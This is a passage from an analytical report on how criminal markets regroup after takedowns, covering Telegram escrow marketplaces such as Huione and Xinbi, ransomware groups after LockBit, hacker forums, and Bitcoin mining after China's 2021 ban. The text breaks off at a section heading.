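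On 28 October 2026, the Interior Ministry announced that police had closed five cryptocurrency exchange services and a forum linked to a drug marketplace, and obtained records of more than 185,000 exchanges. It said police had detained five alleged forum moderators since August 2025, according to Life.ru's *МВД пресекло работу пяти криптообменников и форума наркоплощадки* (2026). The ministry did not name the marketplace. The charges and the moderators' role resemble those in the WayAway case, so the marketplace may well be Kraken.

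Every Russian-language marketplace needs the exchange services, because most buyers have rubles and the sites take bitcoin. Global Ledger found that one exchange service, MomentObmen, sent more than 83% of its transactions to darknet marketplaces over about seven months. Closing a few of these services may do little, since marketplaces list many and new ones open easily. The seized records could matter more if they identify buyers and vendors. If the marketplace is Kraken, Russian police have also begun to put more pressure on the largest hub than on its rivals. That would give users a reason to spread out, which long sentences for couriers do not.

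## Telegram escrow marketplaces after the Huione ban

German police closed Hydra by seizing its servers. Chinese-speaking fraudsters and money launderers have built marketplaces that handle more money than Hydra did, with few servers of their own. Merchants sell through Telegram channels and take payment in USDT, a *stablecoin* (a digital token whose issuer, in this case Tether, tries to keep it worth one dollar). Telegram removed the largest of these marketplaces, Huione Guarantee, in May 2025. Huione had bought a stake in another marketplace five months earlier, so its merchants already had somewhere to move.

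### How a guaranteed deal works

Operators call these marketplaces "guarantee" services because they act as escrow agents between buyers and sellers. Most of the trade is in money laundering and tools for online fraud. The main customers are scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where workers, many of them trafficked, trick people abroad into fake romances and investments.

Suppose a scam centre wants a fake investment website. It can find a vendor through his channel on the marketplace, which he got by registering and paying a security deposit. Once buyer and vendor agree on a price, they join a private chat with a marketplace administrator. The buyer pays the marketplace, the vendor delivers the website, and the administrator releases the payment. If the website doesn't work, the administrator can refund the buyer, using the vendor's deposit if necessary. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains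 Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* (2026) describes these steps in more detail.

Laundering vendors turn the proceeds of fraud into cash or USDT through networks of "money mules", people who move money for a fee. According to TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* (2025), Huione Guarantee typically took deposits of a few thousand dollars from sellers of phishing kits or malware and $20,000 to $70,000 from large laundering operations. Launderers handle their customers' money and could run off with it, so customers need a larger deposit to cover their losses.

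The deposit also ties a vendor to the marketplace, much as ratings do on a drug site, and the vendor may lose it if the operators disappear. Some marketplaces don't let vendors work on any other marketplace at the same time. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) reports that Tajin Group, a phishing and laundering crew, followed this rule when it changed marketplaces in 2026. But TRM Labs found vendors using two marketplaces at once, so either some vendors break the rule or some marketplaces don't have it.

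Many customers keep their money in wallets that the marketplace provides without checking anyone's identity. Payments between these wallets stay inside the marketplace's system, so investigators mostly see the marketplace moving money. As on Hydra, a larger marketplace makes money harder to trace.

### From Huione to Tudou

Huione Group is a Cambodian conglomerate with close links to the country's ruling family, according to RUSI, a London defence think tank. It owned the marketplace and a payments business, Huione Pay. On 1 May 2025 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, named the group a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed a rule to cut it off from American banks. The rule became final in October.

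On 13 May Telegram removed thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels, along with those of a smaller competitor, Xinbi Guarantee. Huione Guarantee had by then renamed itself Haowang Guarantee, though many sources still use the old name. The tracing company Elliptic estimated that Huione Guarantee had processed over $27 billion, and later raised the estimate to $31 billion.

Huione had bought 30% of another marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024. After the ban, it told its merchants to move there, and Tudou's daily inflows rose nearly 70-fold. On 25 May Huione obtained a new Telegram name. It kept its most valued vendors in private rooms under that name and sent the others to Tudou. RUSI calls Huione's announced closure "closer to a rebranding".

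RUSI describes Huione's closure as a reaction to Telegram's ban, but TRM Labs says Huione announced on 11 May, two days before the ban, that it was ending its escrow service. If TRM Labs is right, the operators started moving their merchants before Telegram acted.

Sources also differ on how much trade left Huione. According to Elliptic's June 2025 findings, reported in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*, Huione's receipts had fallen almost to zero, Tudou's had reached Huione's earlier level, and total receipts across such marketplaces showed no lasting fall after one month. TRM Labs, however, estimated that Huione was still handling about $30 million a day, the same as just before the ban and half its 2024 peak.

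TRM Labs and Elliptic may have assigned some of the same payments to different marketplaces, because merchants kept their old wallets when they moved from Huione to Tudou. TRM Labs later reported that Huione's volume had fallen by nearly 100%, which is much closer to Elliptic's account.

### When the operator chooses the next hub

When an English-language drug site closed, its users had to guess where everyone else would go, and they often did not gather on the largest surviving site. Huione's merchants had to guess far less, because its operator named the replacement and owned part of it. That may be why trade recovered in about a month, while Russian-language marketplaces took roughly eight months to recover after Hydra was shut down. The comparison is imperfect because German police seized Hydra's servers and money, while Huione lost only its Telegram channels.

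The arrangement also kept the group's other business going. Tudou had no wallet service, so its vendors stored their money with Huione Pay. Huione Pay's incoming volume rose by 50% after the ban, then settled about 10% above its earlier level.

Other parts of Huione's preparations failed. It had created its own stablecoin, as Lawfare's *Telegram Is Cooperating With Authorities, for Now* notes, but its marketplace still traded in USDT when Telegram closed it. Huione also tried to move users to the messaging app ChatMe, but few switched. Merchants followed the plan where doing so took little effort. Tudou was also on Telegram, used USDT, and worked with the same payments company, whereas moving to ChatMe meant persuading customers to install a new app.

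Huione couldn't control where everyone went after the ban. More than 30 marketplaces competed for its vendors, according to eSecurity Planet's *Tudou Guarantee Successors Expand Cybercrime Marketplace*, and some merchants posted the same listings on several at once. Smaller rivals also gained users.

A successor with the same owners is also a target for whoever is pursuing those owners. Tudou stopped its Telegram escrow business in January 2026, after processing about $12 billion since 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports that Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson was unsure whether this was the first stage of a full closure, because the gambling side kept running. TRM Labs found that Tudou's activity had fallen by about 74%.

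Tudou closed at about the time Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, was arrested. TRM Labs says he had laundered money from scam compounds through Huione Pay and Haowang Guarantee. No source shows that the arrest caused the closure, but it gave anyone connected with Huione a good reason to leave the business. Cambodia had also become a less reliable sanctuary. After Britain and the United States sanctioned Prince Group in 2025, the Cambodian authorities began their largest crackdown on scam centres, and by their own estimate raided 2,500 sites.

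Three marketplaces, Ouyi, Tiancheng and Timi, then competed for Tudou's vendors. The security company Flare found no sign that they shared cryptocurrency wallets, and none dominated the others. An older marketplace with no known agreement with Huione gained more than they did.

### Xinbi's growth and the sanctions

Xinbi soon got its original Telegram name back, so customers could find it where they always had, while Huione never recovered its accounts. TRM Labs thinks this difference probably explains part of Xinbi's greater success after the ban. Researchers asked Telegram to act again, but for more than a year it did not (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). Xinbi's daily inflows nearly doubled between 12 May and 22 December 2025.

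Xinbi also prepared for another ban, but it kept its marketplace and tried to replace the outside services it relied on. From June 2025 it promoted SafeW, an encrypted messaging app from a Singapore company, and XinbiPay, a wallet app from a Cambodian one. Use of both grew sharply in January 2026, when Tudou closed. The wallet's main payout account took in $94.6 million in its first month and about $250 million by March. Far fewer people switched messaging apps. In March Xinbi's escrow channel had about 435,690 subscribers on Telegram and 20,909 on SafeW. ChatMe had failed in the same way, which suggests that users are more attached to their messaging app than to their wallet or marketplace.

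Britain became the first country to sanction Xinbi on 26 March 2026, saying that it profited from human rights abuses in scam centres. The sanctions froze its British assets and barred British people and firms from doing business with it. They omitted SafeW and XinbiPay, according to TRM Labs' *UK Becomes First Country to Sanction Xinbi* (2026), and listed no wallet addresses, according to the compliance company Scorechain (2026). About six weeks after the sanctions, Tajin Group moved its business to Xinbi. By September TRM Labs counted 657,643 subscribers across Xinbi's Telegram presence, about 50% more than in March, though the two counts may cover different channels.

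On 9 September 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned Xinbi, both app companies and 52 wallet addresses. A court had authorised the Justice Department to seize the Telegram channels, and Telegram banned the marketplace. With Tether's help, investigators also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets, including two that held $12 million and collected vendors' payments.

Xinbi's administrators complained to users about Tether's "arbitrary freezing of addresses" and announced a move to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make this very difficult. TRM Labs' latest volume figures end on the day of the ban, so they don't show where Xinbi's 4,600 or more vendors went.

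### How far the tracing companies agree

Published totals for Xinbi range from $8.9 billion to more than $36 billion, mostly because the companies count different things over different periods.

| Source and date | What it counts | Xinbi's total |
|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, early 2026 | Money received | $8.9 billion |
| TRM Labs, early 2026 | All transfers | $17.9 billion |
| Chainalysis, March 2026 | Illicit flows, 2021 to 2025 | over $19.9 billion |
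| TRM Labs, March 2026 | All transfers | $24.2 billion |
| Elliptic, September 2026 | Transactions processed | at least $24 billion |
| TRM Labs, September 2026 | Money received | $17 billion |
| TRM Labs, September 2026 | All transfers | more than $36 billion |

According to BitDegree's *Xinbi Moves $17.9 Billion On-Chain Despite Bans, TRM Reports*, TRM Labs' larger figures add together incoming payments, outgoing payments and transfers between Xinbi's own wallets. A single payment can therefore be counted more than once. The Chainalysis figure comes from a short BingX news item, *UK targets Xinbi with sanctions, citing over $19.9B illicit flows from 2021-2025*, which doesn't specify whether it includes outgoing payments. If it does, it is close to TRM Labs' total of early 2026, but if it counts only receipts, it is more than twice TRM Labs' figure for receipts.

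The US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026) also puts Xinbi's total at over $24 billion. This only weakly confirms Elliptic's estimate, because Elliptic helped the Secret Service with the case and may have supplied the number. The similar TRM Labs figure from March doesn't confirm the estimate, because it dates from six months earlier and includes internal transfers.

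TRM Labs' figures for Xinbi are not always consistent. In March it reported that Xinbi had received $12.1 billion since May 2025, more than the $8.9 billion it had shortly before given as Xinbi's lifetime total. The $12.1 billion is exactly half of the $24.2 billion total for all transfers, so it is probably a mislabeled lifetime figure. TRM Labs' later *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) gives receipts of $17 billion. Part of the increase probably comes from addresses that the company had newly identified.

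Estimates for the trade as a whole also conflict. Schneier cites Elliptic's estimate of about $24 billion a year for Tudou and Xinbi together. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that all Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, a fifth of the $82 billion in illicit cryptocurrency laundered that year. Elliptic's figure may be higher because the marketplaces sell other things besides laundering and a deal can pass through escrow more than once, or because Chainalysis recognises fewer of the wallets.

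All three companies describe the same broad sequence, in which Huione dominated until 2025 and Xinbi then became very large. They are much less clear on whether the trade became less concentrated. TRM Labs wrote in one report that enforcement was driving "fragmentation", and in another about two months later that it was driving "consolidation around more resilient operators". Both reports describe Xinbi and a group of smaller services taking over Huione's business. Without each marketplace's share in the same month, nobody can test either description or calculate a Herfindahl index like Hydra's.

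### Telegram and Tether as points of attack

Huione, Tudou and Xinbi were rivals or partners at different times, but all three depended on Telegram and Tether. Telegram can delete a channel anywhere in the world, and Tether can freeze USDT in any wallet. Both companies can do this without arrests or Cambodia's cooperation. In July 2024, Tether froze a wallet linked to Huione that it suspected of ties to North Korean hackers.

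Companies like Telegram are better targets for enforcement than most marketplaces because they have a legal business to protect and courts can reach them. But their help depends on how they judge the risk to that business. Telegram said in 2025 that it always removed money laundering when it found it, yet it left Xinbi's channels open for about sixteen months after the first ban. Lawfare had doubted from the start that Telegram's stricter moderation would last.

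Users can also make bans less effective by keeping several Telegram usernames, so that if they lose one they still have others. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) describes vendors who buy spare usernames and anonymous phone numbers and attach several names to one account. Tajin Group had traded at least 100 usernames.

Tether's freezes have a more direct effect, because users lose money as well as a meeting place. The sums are still small compared with the trade. If TRM Labs' March and September figures are comparable, Xinbi took in roughly $30 million a day between those months, so the $52.8 million that investigators seized equals less than two days' receipts. The freezes may do more damage by weakening trust. Customers expect a guarantee service to hold their money safely, and Xinbi had to admit that unlocking its funds was taking longer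 than it had expected.

### What happened when spammers lost their banks

Two studies of email spam offer an earlier test of pressure on payments. *Click Trajectories* (2011) analysed three months of spam advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Levchenko and colleagues also made more than 100 purchases, then identified every service a sale depended on, from the web address to the bank that received the customer's card payment.

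Web addresses and servers came from many suppliers, and sellers could replace them quickly and cheaply. But three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Replacing a lost account could take a seller days or weeks, because banks and card networks carry out checks first. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that the banks were the most promising place to intervene.

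The follow-up, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), tracked for about two years how sellers of counterfeit medicines and pirated software responded when companies tried it. Owners of well-known brands made test purchases, identified the bank that took the payment and complained to the card network, which pressed the bank to close the seller's account.

Closing one account did little lasting harm to a seller who had another or could find a new bank, but repeated complaints did much more. Sellers of pirated software were hurt most, because the brand's owner kept buying from them and complaining as new accounts appeared. Many medicine sellers survived for longer, but they had to screen their customers for investigators and turned away some real ones. One seller on an underground forum compared Visa's campaign to napalm. Card companies have since put similar pressure on sites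 that share AI models.

USDT is even more concentrated than the spammers' banking was, since it has only one issuer. But Xinbi's customers can switch payment methods more easily than the spammers' customers, who were ordinary people who wanted to pay by card and would rarely learn another method to buy one packet of pills. Xinbi's customers are professional criminals who already use cryptocurrency, so they can change tokens if the people they deal with do the same. Huione's failed stablecoin suggests that this is still difficult, because a launderer paid in an unfamiliar token has to find somebody who will exchange it.

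Sanctions without suppliers' cooperation have a mixed record. BYEX, a platform that laundered scam money, closed after Britain sanctioned it in 2025. The Russian exchange Garantex kept growing after American sanctions, and Xinbi kept growing after British ones. TRM Labs treats BYEX as evidence that cutting a platform off works, but one closure isn't enough to establish that sanctions caused it.

On the evidence so far, a single ban by an upstream supplier disrupts the trade for no longer than closing a marketplace does. Telegram's 2025 ban ended Huione Guarantee but barely interrupted the trade, and it left Xinbi larger than before. Bans are easier to repeat than police takeovers, because Telegram can delete a successor's channels as soon as someone identifies them, while taking over Hansa required a long police investigation. Elliptic also argued in 2025 that only coordinated and sustained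 removals would disrupt these marketplaces. The September 2026 operation came closer to this than any before it, since it hit Xinbi's channels, funds and substitute apps together. If launderers still accept USDD in large amounts, Tether will lose its leverage over them, and Telegram will be the only one of the two shared suppliers still able to interrupt the trade.

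## Ransomware groups and hacker forums after police takedowns

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt or steal its files, and demand payment. In 2023 one group, LockBit, claimed between 20% and 30% of all publicly listed victims. An international police operation crippled it in February 2024, and no group has held so large a share since. Ransomware is therefore the clearest exception so far to the regrouping seen in drug sales and money laundering, though only a partial one, because early in 2026 it briefly seemed to be gathering around a few groups again.

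### How ransomware groups divide the work

Most large groups offer *ransomware as a service*. An operator supplies the encrypting software, runs a *leak site* that names victims and publishes the files of those who don't pay, and often handles the negotiation. Freelance criminals called *affiliates* carry out the break-ins, and the two sides split any ransom. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) puts the affiliate's usual share at 70% to 80%. Qilin, the most active group of 2025, reportedly paid 80% to 85%, according to *The State of Ransomware* (2025), a quarterly study by the security company Check Point Research.

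An affiliate has to trust the operator to hand over his share, supply working software, and keep no records that would identify him if police reached the servers. The operator has to trust that the affiliate is not an undercover officer, won't make a private deal with the victim, and will avoid targets that would provoke governments to act against the whole group. In 2025 Qilin took an Israeli hospital off its leak site after a researcher contacted the group's administrators, who agreed that an apparent link to terrorism could bring extra pressure.

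Victims also need some trust in the group, because a company has little reason to buy a decryption key unless it expects the key to work. A group with a reputation to protect therefore has a reason to deliver a working key.

### Operation Cronos and the ALPHV theft

Operation Cronos knocked LockBit's sites offline on 19 February 2024. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) then took over the leak site and used it to publicise the group's inner workings, as Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* describes. Affiliates who logged in to their control panel found a message from the police. The NCA also announced that LockBit still held data from victims who had paid, despite promising to delete it.

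LockBit's administrator, known as LockBitSupp, had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. In May 2024, the National Crime Agency named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national, in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him the same day, which made paying LockBit legally risky and its software therefore less useful to affiliates. According to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*, police brought the leak site back again that autumn to announce further arrests, including that of a suspected LockBit developer who was on holiday. Operation Bayonet had similarly damaged drug buyers' trust in marketplaces, but Cronos mainly targeted the people who did LockBit's work.

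By May, LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%, and the remaining attackers were less skilled, according to NCA figures reported by Computer Weekly. LockBit was also claiming other groups' attacks as its own. However, the NCA was measuring the success of its own operation, and the figure covers only LockBit attacks in Britain. The drop would include affiliates who kept attacking under another name.

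Two weeks after Cronos, the operators of a rival group, ALPHV (also called BlackCat), stole from one of their own affiliates. He had attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, and the company's owner had paid a $22 million ransom. In a post on RAMP, a Russian-language hacker forum unrelated to the older drug marketplace of that name, the affiliate complained that ALPHV had kept the whole ransom. The operators put a fake police notice on their site and disappeared.

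This was an exit scam like Evolution's, except that it cheated an affiliate rather than customers. LockBit had guarded against such theft by letting affiliates collect the ransom themselves and pass on its share. Affiliates had now seen police infiltrate LockBit and the other group steal from one of its own affiliates.

### From LockBit to Qilin and The Gentlemen

RansomHub, which opened in February 2024, recruited many of the displaced affiliates and became the leading group. When it closed in April 2025, Qilin set out to recruit its affiliates. Check Point Research found that Qilin's listed victims rose from 36 a month in early 2025 to about 75 a month that summer. Two smaller groups also grew, INC Ransom from 23 to 39 a month and Play from 28 to 33. Other affiliates seem to have set up on their own, since fourteen new groups began listing victims that summer. The closure thus strengthened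 the largest remaining group and also spread ransomware activity across more groups.

Qilin soon lost people in the same way. One affiliate, Hastalamuerte, left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). He had taken the complaint to an underground forum and lost. He then founded The Gentlemen, which offered affiliates 90% of each ransom. The new group listed 40 victims in the last quarter of 2025 and 166 in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it was level with Qilin, or ahead by some counts.

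The table uses figures from Check Point's quarterly reports. The reports give the share of the ten largest groups directly, but most of the leaders' shares come from dividing their victim counts by the total. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) summarises the latest report.

| Period | Largest group | Its share of listed victims | Share of the ten largest groups | Active groups |
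|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LockBit | 20–30% | no figure | no figure |
| January–March 2024 | LockBit, until Cronos | no figure | 68% | 51 |
| January–March 2025 | Cl0p | 17% | 71% | no figure |
| July–September 2025 | Qilin | 14% | 56% | 85 |
| January–March 2026 | Qilin | 16% | 71% | 71 |
| April–June 2026 | Qilin | no figure | 58% | 91 |
| July–September 2026 | Qilin | 13% | 49% | 117 |

RansomHub is missing from the table because its best months fall between the periods the rows cover. Cl0p led in early 2025 only because it listed about 390 victims of a single mass attack at once. Excluding Cl0p's victims, the other nine of the ten largest groups accounted for about 65% of the total that quarter.

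In Check Point Research's figures, the share of the ten largest ransomware groups went from 68% to 71%, down to 56%, back to 71% and then to 49%. Check Point nonetheless described the period from early 2024 to late 2025 as two years of steady fragmentation, followed by a decisive reversal. As late as July 2026, *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that researchers saw the trade consolidating around Qilin. The next quarter was the most dispersed on record, and 42 of its 117 groups had never claimed a victim before.

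The largest group's share has been more stable and has stayed well below LockBit's. The Herfindahl index, which measures concentration, comes to about 0.04 for the third quarter of 2026 if the smaller groups are roughly equal in size. LockBit alone would have contributed between 0.04 and 0.09 to the index in 2023. The index was 0.54 for the five Russian-language drug marketplaces in Global Ledger's 2025 figures.

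Ransomware has also become less profitable. FinCEN (2025), using reports from American financial institutions, counted about $1.1 billion in payments in 2023, up 77% from the year before. The total fell by a third to $734 million in 2024, possibly because of police action against two groups, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). These totals exclude unreported payments. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) traced $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. The company expected the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identified more payments, so the apparent fall may disappear.

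### Why leak sites mislead

Nearly all the victim counts come from the criminals' own leak sites, which mainly list organisations that have not paid. Suppose groups attack 1,000 companies a year, and every company that refuses to pay is listed. If the share that pays falls from 40% to 28%, the number of listed victims rises from 600 to 720 with no change in the number of attacks. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* raises this possibility, and Chainalysis estimates that the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28% in 2025. The same bias distorts market shares, because a group whose victims usually pay looks smaller than it is.

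Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups had also reposted old victims or copied them from other groups' sites. In July 2026 a group called DeadLock published most of its victims for the quarter in one batch, apparently older cases it had never listed before, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

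Monthly rankings of ransomware groups can change when one group publishes many names at once. The Gentlemen led in July 2026, but in August Qilin named 159 organisations and The Gentlemen named 94. IntelFusions' *Qilin retakes the ransomware top spot from The Gentlemen* (2026) attributes much of the swing to publishing habits, since Qilin posts almost daily and The Gentlemen had released 41 names on one day in July. The total number of organisations named by all groups barely changed between the two months.

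Security companies can disagree about which group led even over a whole quarter. Check Point credited Qilin with 366 victims and The Gentlemen with 339 between July and September 2026, while Nord Security, whose figures Palmer reports, counted 363 for Qilin and 383 for The Gentlemen. Their totals for all groups were close, at 2,830 and 2,894, but Nord found an increase of 8.6% over the previous quarter. Check Point's figures imply an increase of 32%, because Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* listed only 2,139 victims for the previous quarter.

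Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware groups on behalf of victims, has separate figures from its own cases. In the third quarter of 2026, The Gentlemen accounted for 6% of them, Qilin for 4%, and attackers working alone, without any group's brand, for another 6%, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Companies that hire a negotiator are not typical victims, and Coveware doesn't say how many cases it handled. But its data come from people dealing with an actual attack, and they point to even less concentration than the leak sites do.

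### Hacker forums and fraud shops

Ransomware groups recruit affiliates on hacker forums, where people also trade stolen data and access to company networks. These forums are hubs too, and because the groups rely on them, forum members can shut a group out. The Russian-language forum XSS had banned LockBitSupp after a dispute with another user. When he asked to return in September 2025, members voted and the ban stayed. He relaunched LockBit on RAMP instead.

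Police arrested the alleged administrator of XSS and seized its main address in July 2025, though a version of the forum carried on. American authorities seized RAMP in January 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises*, reports that Russian-speaking users have struggled to replace the relationships they had built on the two forums. Among English-language forums, several revivals of BreachForums, a market for stolen data, compete with clones and with rivals such as DarkForums and PwnForums. A new forum can copy the old one's name and design, but it lacks the old administrators, escrow service and records of members' past deals, and users can't easily tell who runs it.

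Gibson's figures come from two years of monitoring by Check Point. Average weekly posts by *initial access brokers*, hackers who sell a way into a company's network, fell 28%, from 471 before the XSS seizure to 339 afterwards. But recorded data breaches and leaks rose from 273 a month before April 2025 to 315 a month since.

Check Point's researchers could not confirm whether the brokers had moved to private chats, and other figures give that idea little support. Darkweb IQ, a security company whose data appear in the Chainalysis report, saw private offers of access fall too, from 1,127 in June 2025 to 641 in December, though no monitor sees all private deals. Scarcity doesn't explain the drop, because the average price of access also fell, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, which Darkweb IQ blames on oversupply.

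Fraud shops have also scattered. The security company Rapid7 found that buyers moved to smaller specialist shops and Telegram channels after police dismantled large markets (IntelFusions, *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns*, 2026). One shop, Styx, rents advertising space to sellers who do most of their business on their own Telegram channels.

Rapid7 gives no market shares, and the "smaller" specialist shops it describes can still be large. By some estimates, one of them, BlackPass, has sold hundreds of millions of accounts. Many of the scattered sellers also depend on Telegram, so although the trade has lost its central market, one company could still interrupt much of it.

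### Why no new LockBit has appeared

The most obvious explanation for the weak regrouping is that affiliates who can break into companies can do so for any group. VPN Central's *Ransomware Market Consolidates Around Qilin, LockBit 5.0, The Gentlemen, and Hyflock* cites a study by the security company Flare, which found that people who claimed experience with LockBit or Qilin were launching or promoting rival programmes. The founder of The Gentlemen seems to have brought a large stock of already compromised devices with him.

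But if skills are easy to move, an affiliate can join the largest group as easily as leave it. In the drug trade, portable reputations helped vendors regroup, because they could use their encryption keys to re-establish themselves on the next large marketplace. Portable skills explain why attacks continue after a takedown, but not, by themselves, why the attackers don't all end up in the same place.

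Ransomware lacks the network effect that draws drug buyers and vendors to the same site. It has no buyers to attract, and affiliates find their own victims, so an affiliate gains little from the presence of other affiliates. In the earlier model, *b* is small, much as it was for Reuter's bookmakers. A large group can still offer good software, help with negotiation, and a reputation that victims trust.

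Criminals have less and less reason to join a ransomware group for its software. The source code of the Babuk ransomware leaked in 2021 and LockBit's software kit leaked in 2022, and other criminals reused both. Internal records leaked in May 2026 showed that about nine people ran The Gentlemen. According to Check Point, the group's administrator had built its entire control panel in three days with AI coding tools. In the autumn, Spanish and German police dismantled another group, KillSec, and arrested a suspected operator aged 16.

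But the timing doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation. LockBit was at its strongest in 2023, after those leaks, and AI coding tools were available during the consolidation of early 2026. Cheap software lets affiliates leave a group but doesn't give them a reason to. Writing good ransomware is also still difficult. A bug in the software of Obscura, a small group, permanently destroys any file larger than a gigabyte, even if the victim pays.

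The operator's cut gives ransomware crews a reason to switch operators or work alone. Coveware's median ransom in the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000. A crew that collects ten ransoms of that size a year pays its operator $800,000 at a 20% cut, or half that at The Gentlemen's 10%. The fee is worth paying only if the crew keeps more after paying it than it could collect alone.

Much of the extra income depends on victims trusting a group's name, and that trust is declining. Many groups now steal data without encrypting anything, so victims who pay get only a promise that the data will be deleted. Leaked chats from one such gang, the Silent Ransom Group, identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Nearly 80% of Coveware's cases now end without a payment. Corsin Camichel, founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that "loyalty and brand names matter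 less" than access, tools and negotiating skill. In 2025, however, Check Point Research expected affiliates to return to established brands because small groups have less reason to keep their word.

LockBit's attempted return tested that argument. The group launched a new version in September 2025, asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500, and listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth most of any ransomware group. It then listed fewer each quarter and had dropped out of the top ten by the third. Pogorelec reports that researchers suggest its former affiliates had formed new partnerships and saw no reason to go back. Khoroshev still had his freedom, his software and his brand, so lost trust is a plausible reason for the failure. The Gentlemen's rise shows that affiliates will also quickly trust a newcomer who pays enough.

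Personal trust is a better explanation for the forums and fraud shops, where the network effect should still draw users to the same place. Buyers of stolen data need sellers as much as drug buyers do, yet they have not settled on a successor to BreachForums. A forum deal often depends on knowing the other person and the moderator, while a drug marketplace can rely more on escrow and hundreds of reviews. Police have also repeatedly targeted the replacements, and users who have watched several versions disappear have reason to wait before joining the next.

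The scattered groups still share suppliers. In 2025, police and sanctions authorities increasingly targeted these suppliers, including Zservers, a hosting company that LockBit had used. Google and others also disrupted IPIDEA, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from, and Google found that the same people controlled several apparently separate brands. Chainalysis thinks such action raises costs for many groups at once, but concedes that it has not drastically reduced attacks.

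## Bitcoin mining after China's ban

A drug marketplace or ransomware group can reopen wherever someone will rent it a server. Bitcoin mining is harder to move because it needs warehouses of specialised machines and a large supply of electricity. It is also legal in most countries. It belongs among these cases because China, then the world's main mining centre, banned it in 2021, and because AI development also depends on specialised chips and electricity.

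Miners maintain the public record of bitcoin payments. Their machines gather new payments into a *block* and race to find a number that gives a rare kind of result when scrambled together with the block. The only known method is to try numbers one after another, trillions of times a second. The first miner to succeed adds the block to the record and receives new bitcoin. This happens about every ten minutes, and the prize is now 3.125 bitcoin, according to Protos' *New research suggests Bitcoin mining centralized around Bitmain*. The network's total computing power is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

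About every two weeks, the bitcoin software resets the puzzle's difficulty to keep blocks arriving at the same pace, so the puzzle gets easier when machines leave. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) reports that the difficulty fell by 9.13% on 14 November 2026. Each machine still running would then earn about 10% more bitcoin on average.

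### The fall and recovery of 2021

China had 75.53% of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), an update from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Miners had gone there for cheap power and nearby chip factories. *The Looming Threat of China* (2018) cites an estimate that the electricity to mine one bitcoin cost two-thirds as much there as in the United States. But China's share was falling before the ban. The news site ForkLog reported a Cambridge figure of 46% for April 2021.

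The crackdown began in May, and the network's total computing power fell by 38% in June. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) uses the drop in total computing power to estimate bitcoin's exposure to the ban at 51%. Both figures are close to China's share, so most Chinese miners must have switched off. They could have disguised their location, but that would not have lowered the total, which researchers infer from how quickly blocks appear.

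Total computing power fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It had almost returned to its earlier level by 21 December, at 193.64 EH/s, and set a record of 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. That recovery took about six months, whereas English-language drug trade typically recovered within days of a website closing. Drug traders only had to find a new website, but miners had to ship machines and find buildings with spare power.

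Recovery was likely because a ban in one country raises the reward for mining everywhere else. The bitcoin software pays out the same total however many machines are running. Once the difficulty has adjusted to a 38% loss of computing power, each remaining machine earns about 61% more bitcoin than before (1/0.62 ≈ 1.61). *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) concludes that computing power should eventually recover unless the ban permanently lowers bitcoin's price, though a shortage of new machines could delay this. Bitcoin's price reached a record in November 2021, which helped the recovery.

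A fall in price can have a more lasting effect than a ban. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026. Philpot (2026) found in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* that by the third quarter of 2026 the network's computing power was about 12% below its December peak. RBC Crypto reported in *В Glassnode сравнили тренд в майнинге с исходом из Китая* that computing power in November was lower than a year earlier for the first time in five years.

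### Where the machines went

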